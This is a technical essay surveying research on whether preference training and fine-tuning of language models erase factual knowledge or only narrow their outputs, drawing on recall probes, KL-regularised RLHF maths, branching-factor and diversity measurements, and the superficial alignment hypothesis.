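The formula also gives an upper limit on p after a run of misses. The highest p that would still produce n misses in a row at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. This limit is 22% per draw after 12 misses and 2.3% after 128. Even after 128 misses, the fact may be in the weights. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring out 6% to 13% of the answers that had never appeared in 128 samples.

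A sampling temperature below 1 makes short runs even less informative. Khalil and Mourad's full system samples at 0.7. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a single wrong answer 90%, that temperature cuts the right answer's share to about 4%. Twelve draws would then miss the right answer 60% of the time.

The ceiling can also overstate a model's knowledge, because a model can guess a number correctly by luck. For example, a model that has learned only that a lake covers between 100 and 1,000 square kilometres might spread its guesses evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. A guess counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value, and that band takes up ln(1.05/0.95)/ln(10), or about 4.3%, of the range. Eight guesses would include at least one correct answer 30% of the time, and twelve would do so 41% of the time. A model with more varied output gets more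 of these lucky hits, which could favour base models.

Apply this to the tuned Gemma 3 27B, using its chat figures. It won the vote on 59 questions, produced the right area at least once on ten more, and never produced it on 31. These figures fit two opposite accounts of the 41 questions on which it lost the vote:

- It still has all 41 areas, but each has only a 2% to 4% chance of appearing per draw. About ten would then appear in 8 to 12 draws.
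- It has lost all 41 and is guessing at roughly the right size. Lucky guesses would then produce about 12 to 17 hits, more than the ten it got.

The probe cannot tell these accounts apart. Drawing 128 samples would not help much with areas either, because the guesser in the example would hit the right value 99.7% of the time. It would work better for facts with names as answers, where a lucky hit is far less likely. For numbers, a researcher could check whether the right value comes up more often than wrong values of a similar size. (Other ways to test for stored knowledge come later.)

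The vote is stronger evidence because lucky guesses vary and seldom win a vote. The fall from 88% to 58% is also far too large to be explained by having only 100 questions. In about three cases out of ten, the right area went from being the model's usual answer to being a rare or absent one. Anyone using such a prompt therefore loses access to that knowledge, whether or not the model still stores it.

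### Could the test be unfair to tuned models?

An unfinished sentence resembles the text a base model was trained on, but an aligned model has since been trained to respond in conversations, so the same prompt is not equally familiar to both. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adds to this concern by reporting that models encode the same fact partly separately for different tasks, which means a test in a single format measures only part of a model's knowledge.

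But the tuned Gemma 3 27B did no better in its own chat format. In the full contest, it scored 0.568 by chat and about 0.60 with the completion system. Mistral Small 3.2, which Khalil and Mourad had only in a tuned version, scored 0.613 by chat and 0.615 by completion. If unfinished sentences seriously disadvantaged tuned models, both models should have scored clearly higher by chat. A third format might still bring out more of the missing facts.

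Formatting problems may also make a model appear to have lost facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* studied fine-tuning for a medical task rather than for alignment. After the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on medical exam questions, its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 19.3% to 11.6% on PopQA, which includes many facts about little-known people and things. Of the 300 lost TriviaQA answers the researchers examined, 77.3% were too long or in the wrong format for the scorer, which required an exact match. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300.

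The same explanation is less convincing for Gemma 3. Khalil and Mourad's full system already includes worked examples and extracts the answer from the text, but the 0.085 drop remained.

The probe covers only numerical facts, so rounding could explain part of the fall. Lake Constance, for example, has an area of 536 square kilometres. A model that replies "500" is 7% too low and gets no credit, though many users would accept the answer. The vote could therefore fall if tuning made a model round more often.

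Khalil and Mourad also chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions on which they scored it. They acknowledge that this makes the figures slightly too high, and that it helps a model more when its results vary a lot between wordings. This could distort a gap of eight points but is unlikely to create a gap of 30. The more serious limit is that they tested only four pairs of models, three of them from Google, so we cannot tell from the study how common a large loss is.

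### Other comparisons on rare facts

Developers' own reports provide a rough check on more models. Several give scores for both the base and aligned versions on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, or on its revision, SimpleQA Verified. The figures below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-4.5* (2025) and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), which also reports tests of DeepSeek-V3.

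| Model | Base | Aligned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 55.2% | 45.0% | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 55.2% | 57.9% | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 30.1% | 23.1% | −7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum reasoning | 30.1% | 34.1% | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 35.3% | 31.0% | −4.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 30.0% | 26.4% | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.5% | 27.7% | +1.2 |

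Both DeepSeek-V4 models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 did worse than their base models when they answered in their ordinary way or without reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. The losses are smaller than Gemma 3's on areas, and the models that had them improved on multiple-choice tests. Kimi K2, for instance, rose from 87.8% to 89.5% on MMLU, and GLM-4.5 rose from 86.1% to 90.0%, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would miss the losses.

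These comparisons are less well matched than Khalil and Mourad's. Kimi K2's base version saw five worked examples before each question and DeepSeek-V4's base versions saw 25, which encourages a short, direct guess. The aligned versions were tested differently. Differences in scoring may instead have disadvantaged some base models, because DeepSeek and GLM's developers required an exact match from theirs, which probably marked some good answers wrong.

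Aligned models can also decline to answer, and SimpleQA gives no credit for that. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) found that the aligned Llama 3.1 8B did not attempt 89.0% of the original SimpleQA questions. It got 1.7% of all the questions right but 15.1% of those it attempted, so a low score from such a model is weak evidence of what it has stored. Gemma 3 12B and 27B left only 0.3% unattempted, so declining to answer is unlikely to explain their poor recall of areas.

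DeepSeek's results with reasoning are the best evidence in this group that aligned models store more facts than they readily give. The aligned V4-Pro scored 45.0% when it answered at once and 57.9% when it could reason at length. Both scores came from the same weights, so training cannot have erased the facts behind the extra correct answers. Some of those answers may have been deduced rather than recalled, and the model may still have lost other facts that its base version could recall, but the score without reasoning clearly understates what the aligned model can recall.

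*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that aligned models did at least as well overall as their base versions in every family. It tested whether models know how characteristics are distributed in real populations. On several tasks, the score rose from zero, probably because the base models could not handle the task format. Alignment is unlikely to have taught them the statistics from scratch. Scores did fall on some individual tasks, including some in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

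The losses may be concentrated in rare facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that reward models learn from small datasets dominated by common topics, so RLHF trains a model to hedge or answer generically about obscure ones. Their survey includes no original measurements, and the contrast between SimpleQA and MMLU is weak support because the two tests differ in format as well as in the obscurity of their facts. Khalil and Mourad's contest results allow a fairer comparison, since all the questions require free recall. The gap between the base system and the tuned chat system was 0.203 for areas and 0.156 for seating capacities, but only 0.012 for the land borders of countries, which are much better known.

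## Why does preference training concentrate a model's answers?

Preference training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and small differences in score can produce very large differences in probability. A correct answer that the base model gave fairly often can become very rare. This could account for some of the recall that Gemma 3 lost, since a short probe usually misses very rare answers.

### The distribution that training aims for

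RLHF usually weighs the average reward against a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the SFT model. For one prompt x, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Both sums run over every possible response y. The trained model gives y the probability π(y|x), the reference model gives it π_ref(y|x), and r(x, y) is its reward. The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

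To find the best π, multiply each response's old probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the optimum. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum using a rearranged formula.

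Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] × exp( [r(x, a) − r(x, b)] / β )

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of variety to this ratio. Each extra β of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival answer by e, about 2.7.

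Suppose a user asks for the name of a band from Manchester, and the reference model gives only four answers, all valid. The probabilities and rewards here are invented.

| | Oasis | The Smiths | The Stone Roses | The Hollies | Chance that The Hollies appear in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 96% |
| β = 1 | 54% | 29% | 13% | 4% | 93% |
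| β = 0.1 | 79% | 17% | 3% | 0.4% | 22% |
| β = 0.05 | 92% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Equal rewards, any β | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 96% |

The Hollies' reward is 0.3 lower than Oasis's, which is 3β when β is 0.1, so training divides their odds against Oasis by e³, or about 20. Oasis goes from being ten times as likely as The Hollies to about 200 times as likely, but the average reward rises only from 0.925 to 0.975.

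A reward gap of 0.3 can reflect a very weak preference. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers a to b is 1/(1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])). With a gap of 0.3, raters choose Oasis over The Hollies 57% of the time, but a model trained at β = 0.1 almost never names The Hollies. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that this kind of "preference collapse" can happen even with a perfect reward model. However, developers often rescale rewards, so the strength of the penalty at a given β can vary between systems.

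### Does the KL penalty cause the narrowing?

Two papers draw opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that had some under the reference model, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is built into the objective. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.01, the probability of The Hollies would be about one in 100 trillion.

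*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the concentration of answers to the reward term, and the KL penalty only limits this effect. This fits the table, where a larger β preserves more variety. The penalty fails to prevent concentration when it is weak compared with the differences in reward between answers.

If all four bands earn the same reward, exp(r/β) is the same for each and cancels out, so their proportions do not change. If wrong answers earn less, all four bands become more likely. The optimum therefore concentrates probability on some valid answers only when their rewards differ. But equal rewards also preserve any imbalance already in the reference model, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues include them among the common settings that tend to produce a single peak.

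In practice, training can also narrow the distribution more than the optimum requires. An answer with a 5% chance is absent from about two in three batches of eight samples. When a batch mixes right and wrong answers, the update raises the probability of the correct answers that appeared, and The Hollies can lose probability because it was not among them. Later batches may reverse the loss, but an answer whose probability has drifted close to zero is rarely sampled, so training has few opportunities to raise it again.

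DPO has a different side effect. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start at 10%, and training cuts the preferred response to 8% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss improves, but 11 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair. Liu cites research on a related "squeezing effect", in which DPO concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

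### Raters' preference for familiar text

In the worked example, the most common answer gets the highest reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this is typical, because people favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process.

To check for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score, then measured how probable a base model found each response. Their model of the reward is

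r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, ε is noise, and α is the extra weight raters give to typical text. The estimates of α are 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM-4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07. Among equally correct responses, raters therefore tended to find the more predictable one more helpful.

Putting this reward into the optimum gives

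π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If several answers are equally useful, the exponential cancels and only the power γ remains, which has the same effect as sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 1/γ. For example, if α equals β, γ is 2, so a user sampling at temperature 1 would get what the reference model gives at temperature 0.5. The four bands would go from 50, 30, 15 and 5% to about 68, 25, 6 and 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked aligned models to name a US state. All 50 states are equally correct, but the models repeatedly gave a few, such as California and Texas.

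The estimates of α do not measure how strong this effect is in a real model, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity or organisation, so if predictable text is often clearer, some of the apparent bias is a reasonable preference for better writing.

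Developers also use language models as judges, and these have a similar tendency. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that judges that seem to favour their own writing actually favour any text they can easily predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge. Each generation of models is therefore less likely to judge the next by ever narrower standards.

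### Narrowing from supervised fine-tuning

SFT can concentrate a model's answers even without preferences. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of answers in the training examples. If those examples answer every request for a Manchester band with "Oasis", the model that fits them best always gives that answer, even if nobody considers it better than The Smiths.

The variety of the examples therefore matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found this in two versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, while the "Instruct" version learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings,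 which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

| Stage | Think, change as a share of base diversity | Instruct, change as a share of base diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

The two versions ended up with a nearly equal range of answers. DPO narrowed Think's range only slightly, probably because SFT had already narrowed it so much. A stage's measured effect therefore depends on the stages before it, which makes it harder to attribute the narrowing to SFT or DPO in general.

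The comparison of datasets is partly confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT. This second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but the experiment cannot establish whether that diversity had survived in the weights or the new examples restored it.

When Olmo 3's developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the resulting models kept 93% of its diversity on average, even without a KL penalty. That fits the equal-rewards case, because a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives all correct answers the same reward. But these models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

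The chat format may also narrow a model's output. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the role markers in chat prompts made instruction-tuned models produce similar responses to open-ended requests, even at high temperature.

### The branching factor

The *branching factor* is the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

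B(x) = exp( H(Y|x) / N )

H(Y|x) is the entropy of the response Y, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is its length in tokens. The branching factor would be 4 if a model chose evenly among four tokens at every step, and 1 if only one token were possible at every step. If each Manchester band were a single token, training at β = 0.1 would cut the branching factor from 3.1 to 1.9.

Yang and colleagues estimated the entropy from 50 samples per prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, because it is impossible to list every possible response. They compared base and aligned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the aligned models. At the start of a response, the difference could be as large as 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an aligned one. Alignment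 affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the model conditioning on its own text, and alignment lowers the branching factor at the start of the response.

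OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series as Olmo 3, has public checkpoints from each stage of training. On a story-writing task, the branching factor fell as follows:

| Model | Drop from SFT | Drop from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT had more effect than DPO in the smaller model and less in the larger one, so which stage matters most varies even within one family. In a separate set of public checkpoints, SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, each brought it down to 2.17. This second drop is small per token, but it compounds over ten tokens to cut the effective number of continuations by more than half.

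The gap between base and aligned models also depends heavily on the test. On science questions, with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, Llama 3 70B's branching factor was 1.31 before alignment and 1.28 after. A user who already samples conservatively on a well-specified task may notice little narrowing from alignment.

Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment mostly steers a model toward a narrow set of responses that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the 70B base model write responses but let a small aligned model supply the next word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. The small model supplied most of its words early in the response, and the base model's branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next words) then dropped. A few words in an assistant's style were enough to narrow the base model's output without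 changing its weights. This supports the idea that alignment can redirect a model without rewriting much of what it has stored, although it doesn't prove that alignment training works only this way.

### When every sample agrees

Liu looked at whole responses instead of tokens. For each TruthfulQA question, Liu sampled ten at temperature 1 and grouped responses whose pairs of adjacent characters overlapped by at least 40%. The *single-cluster rate* is the share of questions for which all ten responses fall into one group.

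The table gives results for the first 200 questions, with the average number of clusters per question in brackets. Zephyr is an aligned model built on Mistral 7B. Tülu 3's last stage also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.0% (9.28) | 1.5% (8.63) | 4.0% (8.01) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.0% (9.46) | 0.0% (9.02) | 0.5% (9.31) |
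| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (9.26) | no public checkpoint | 28.5% (3.58) |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not, but the evidence for this is weak. In Zephyr, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions, and SFT reduced the average number of clusters by as much as DPO did. In Tülu 3, the number of clusters rose in the final stage. Qwen3-14B shows by far the largest effect, but without an SFT checkpoint we cannot tell which stage caused it.

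The rates also depend on how Liu measured them. Most of the tests cut responses off at 40 tokens, and longer responses have more room to differ. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 32% to 8%. On the 200 questions in the table, Qwen3-14B's rate was only 6% to 9% when models judged whether two responses imply each other. Grouping by embeddings gave 79% on all 790 questions, compared with 40% for character overlap. Liu also reports that the rate rose from 28% to 55% as the overlap threshold went from 0.3 to 0.5, although a stricter threshold should split more responses apart and lower the rate. The difference between Qwen's base and aligned versions is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

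Results for the Tülu 3 family are very different on poems. Zhang and colleagues found that the embedding diversity of the 70B version's poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Their test differs from Liu's in model size, task and measure, so a low single-cluster rate on factual questions does not guarantee variety elsewhere.

Agreement between samples makes errors harder to detect, because many detection methods rely on disagreement. *Semantic entropy*, for example, groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a spread across groups as a sign of uncertainty. If all ten samples fall into one group, the score is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu measured the probability that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On questions where all the samples fell into one group, the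 result for the sampling methods was exactly 0.5, because every answer received the same uncertainty score.

The token entropy of a single response still carried a weak signal, scoring 0.603 on the same questions. The signal survives because a model can spread probability across several tokens and still give the same answer every time. In Zephyr, average token entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, about two-thirds of the original. A user who asks an aligned model the same question ten times may therefore mistake consistency for knowledge, even when the token probabilities indicate some uncertainty.

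### Variety and information

None of these measures counts facts. The branching factor counts "Oasis", "It's Oasis" and "The answer is Oasis" as different paths, so a model can lower it by settling on one wording without losing an answer. Different measures can also move in opposite directions. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, Think's stories became more varied in vocabulary (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more alike in content (the embedding distance between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

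Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning, but they don't show which ideas have disappeared or whether those ideas were correct. Comparing samples also ignores how much each one contains. Suppose an aligned model answers the Manchester question with the same list of all four bands every time. Its single-cluster rate would be 100% and its branching factor would be at its minimum of 1, yet a single response would give the user every name the base model produced across dozens of samples.

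## Does narrower output mean less information?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that alignment removes little useful information, even though it makes a model's samples more alike. On their account, it drops unhelpful content and combines the rest into one long answer. Each response then covers more views, although the views vary less from sample to sample.

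### One long answer in place of several

Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its aligned Chat version on questions that have no single right answer. They used 434 short questions on disputed subjects and 50 broader requests, such as how to manage time better, and sampled five responses to each at temperature 0.5. They also tested the base model with URIAL, a prompt containing three sample replies in an assistant's style.

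GPT-4 rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Similarity is the share of distinct word stems that two responses have in common, averaged over all pairs. The table gives the result for disputed questions, then for broader requests.

| Model | Helpfulness | Similarity between samples | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 / 3.08 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 37 / 149 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.00 / 4.34 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 203 / 261 |
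| Chat | 4.78 / 4.94 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 412 / 552 |

The Chat responses were two to three times as similar to one another as the base responses, but four to eleven times as long. To see whether they left out anything useful, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 score how fully a Chat response covered the content of each base response to the same question. Base responses with a lot of content that the Chat response lacked tended to be unhelpful, such as one that was a block of computer data. Helpful base responses mostly made points that the Chat response also made.

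On the disputed questions, GPT-4 also sorted responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model usually took one side, while the Chat version usually presented both and varied much less from sample to sample. Someone who asks such a question once therefore gets a broader answer from the aligned model.

The coverage result is weaker evidence. GPT-4 judged the helpfulness of the whole base response, so a rambling response with one unusual, correct fact would count as unhelpful. The loss of that fact would then not be counted. Lake and colleagues also measured coverage by word overlap, which penalises short answers. If a 20-word answer appears in full within a 200-word one, the overlap is 0.1, although nothing is missing.

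They acknowledge that they used two English datasets, models of up to 7 billion parameters and imperfect automatic measures. They also did not count individual facts, so a model could present both sides of every dispute and still have lost facts such as the lake areas that Khalil and Mourad asked for.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lake and colleagues take their results as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of what a model knows and can do, and that alignment mainly teaches it what style and format to use when answering people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

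Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B without reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples, three-quarters of them from online communities and the rest mostly written by hand. Human raters compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of leading assistants from April 2023. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Bard's on 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%.

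A thousand examples can hold little of the knowledge needed to answer 300 varied prompts, so most of it must have come from pretraining. This shows that light fine-tuning can bring out a lot of what a model knows. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare what the model knew before and after fine-tuning, so some knowledge may have been lost. Their experiment also doesn't show that the much heavier training behind commercial models preserves knowledge as well.

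#### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model token by token. They had Chat respond to 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token Chat had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

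The tokens that ranked lower mostly reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In a response about dogs, the base model's first choice matched Chat's on "Chihuahua" and on most of the facts about the breed. The two models also diverged less as a response went on, which fits the finding that alignment narrows the branching factor most at the start.

If the base model already favours the right words, a prompt might be enough to get them. Lin and colleagues designed URIAL to test this. It consists of general instructions and the three sample replies, about 1,000 tokens in all, and stays the same for every question. GPT-4 rated the factual accuracy of the responses from 1 to 5:

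| Model | Base, simple prompt | Base with URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Three examples could not have taught the models the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. The gain therefore came from knowledge that the base models already stored but rarely expressed when given a simple prompt, unless GPT-4 gave higher scores only for better presentation.

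Lake and colleagues' most successful prompt for imitating the aligned model gave the base model sample replies from the aligned model and a summary of its answer to the question at hand. On the broader requests, the closest of five base responses had an overlap of 0.33 with an aligned response, while two aligned responses had an average overlap of 0.34 with each other. This test favors the base model, because the summary supplies much of the content and the base model's figure is a best of five rather than an average.

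#### What these comparisons miss

These experiments show that a base model can produce most of what its aligned version produces, but the dispute over breadth is about whether the aligned model can still produce what the base model could. Comparing tokens can't settle this because it examines only the aligned model's output. If the aligned model had lost a fact, the fact would never appear in its response, so the comparison would not mark any position as changed.

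Lin and colleagues found a possible case of forgetting. When prompted with URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the aligned version said that Facebook had not changed its name. They suggest that fine-tuning can make a model forget, but this is only one question, and the two models had different prompts. The example does show that two models can match on the great majority of tokens and still give different answers to a factual question.

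#### How much does it take to bring knowledge out?

Other researchers dispute the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that the performance of Llama and Mistral models kept rising as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples. Suitable post-training also made the models much better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that changing only a model's output layer makes it safer and less toxic, but leaves a gap on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

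*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to settle the argument by measuring how much extra information a model needs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, it defines complexity as

C(T_δ | θ) = min{ length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

P is a program that can use the model and may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of weight changes. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs, whose lengths give an upper limit.

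A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring an early base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. The base version of SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score, whereas the post-trained version reached an even higher score with only about a kilobyte. Pretraining therefore makes strong performance possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. The post-training data included examples from the same mathematics dataset, which could explain part of the reduction.

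On this view, Raghavendra and colleagues' results are compatible with the hypothesis, because a short program may score close to the maximum while the last few points require much more information.

The researchers did not test factual recall, but the same method could work for it. One could compare the shortest programs that get the base and aligned versions of Gemma 3 to give 90% of the lake areas correctly. A program that listed the areas would also pass, so the model's knowledge would count only if it made the program shorter than the list. Alignment could shorten the program needed for some facts and lengthen it for others.

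### Do changed weights mean lost knowledge?

The main objection to the hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge. A different Lin makes this objection in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. On this view, developers should check for lost knowledge each time they fine-tune, while keeping any external filters the same.

Some fine-tuning severely reduces scores on knowledge tests. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama 13B fell from 42.5% to 30.3% on MMLU after training on instructions generated by a language model. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about 70% of its advantage over chance. The score doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge or became worse at answering exam questions.

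However, changed weights do not necessarily mean lost knowledge. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with the results of *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the network represents the difference, regardless of what the model answers.

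The probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, with or without negation. Several base models still gave poor answers about negated statements, and post-training corrected this by getting the models to use information they already contained.

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The probes still separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers got worse on average. In two models with public checkpoints from each stage, the change happened during SFT and came mainly from weights in the early layers.

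Laubrock's results count against a simple version of either argument. Training can alter weights deep in a network and change its answers considerably while the relevant information stays readable inside it. So changed weights don't prove that knowledge is gone, and alignment may have made deep changes even where knowledge survives. The evidence on factual memory is limited because the model has to infer a text's origin from the text in the prompt, and because recognising a true statement is easier than recalling the fact unprompted.

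When only the base model gives a fact, the tests described for Oasis can decide whether the aligned model has lost it. The first test is to reword the question in different ways and see if the aligned model ever gives the answer. If it never does, the next is to check for a trace of the fact using probes or by seeing if the model relearns it unusually fast.

### What users see by default

Even if alignment erases no knowledge, people who ask ordinary questions may see only a small part of what a model can produce. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish *accessible diversity*, the range of valid answers that ordinary prompts produce, from *latent diversity*, the range that deliberate probing recovers. They tested ten aligned models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Llama 4.

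#### Famous people

In one task, the models either named a well-known person from one of six professions or wrote a short article, biography, poem, quotation or story about such a person. Kirsten and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of the 36 prompts at temperature 1. They compared the names with Wikipedia's lists and had GPT-4o judge whether names missing from the lists were valid.

| Profession | People on Wikipedia's list | Named by at least one model | Share |
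|---|---|---|---|
| Women philosophers | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemists | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientists | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicists | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poets | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composers | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

The shares are low partly because the lists include many people whom few would call well known. The repetition within each model is more striking. All 100 of Llama 4's articles on a physicist were about Stephen Hawking. Across the 36 prompts, ten samples from a model contained an average of only 1.9 (Gemini 3) to 4.0 (Qwen 2.5) different valid names.

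Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 changed Gemini 3's wording, but the people it named stayed nearly the same, as one would expect from a very concentrated distribution. In the Manchester example with β at 0.05, a temperature of 1.5 would raise the chance of The Hollies only from 0.02% to about 0.3%.

Changing the prompt worked far better. Kirsten and colleagues tried listing the names already given and excluding them, asking "Can you suggest a different person?" in the same conversation, and requesting ten responses at once. The table shows how many different valid names appeared in ten responses to each prompt.

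| Way of asking | Average per model | All ten models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt ten times | 54 | 227 |
| Ten responses at once | 107 | 345 |
| Excluding earlier names | 130 | 275 |
| Asking for someone different | 136 | 511 |

A short extra request doubled the number of names a typical model gave. The weights didn't change, so the models had stored the missing names but rarely gave them by default. Exclusion produced many names per model but fewer across models, because it led different models to name mostly the same people.

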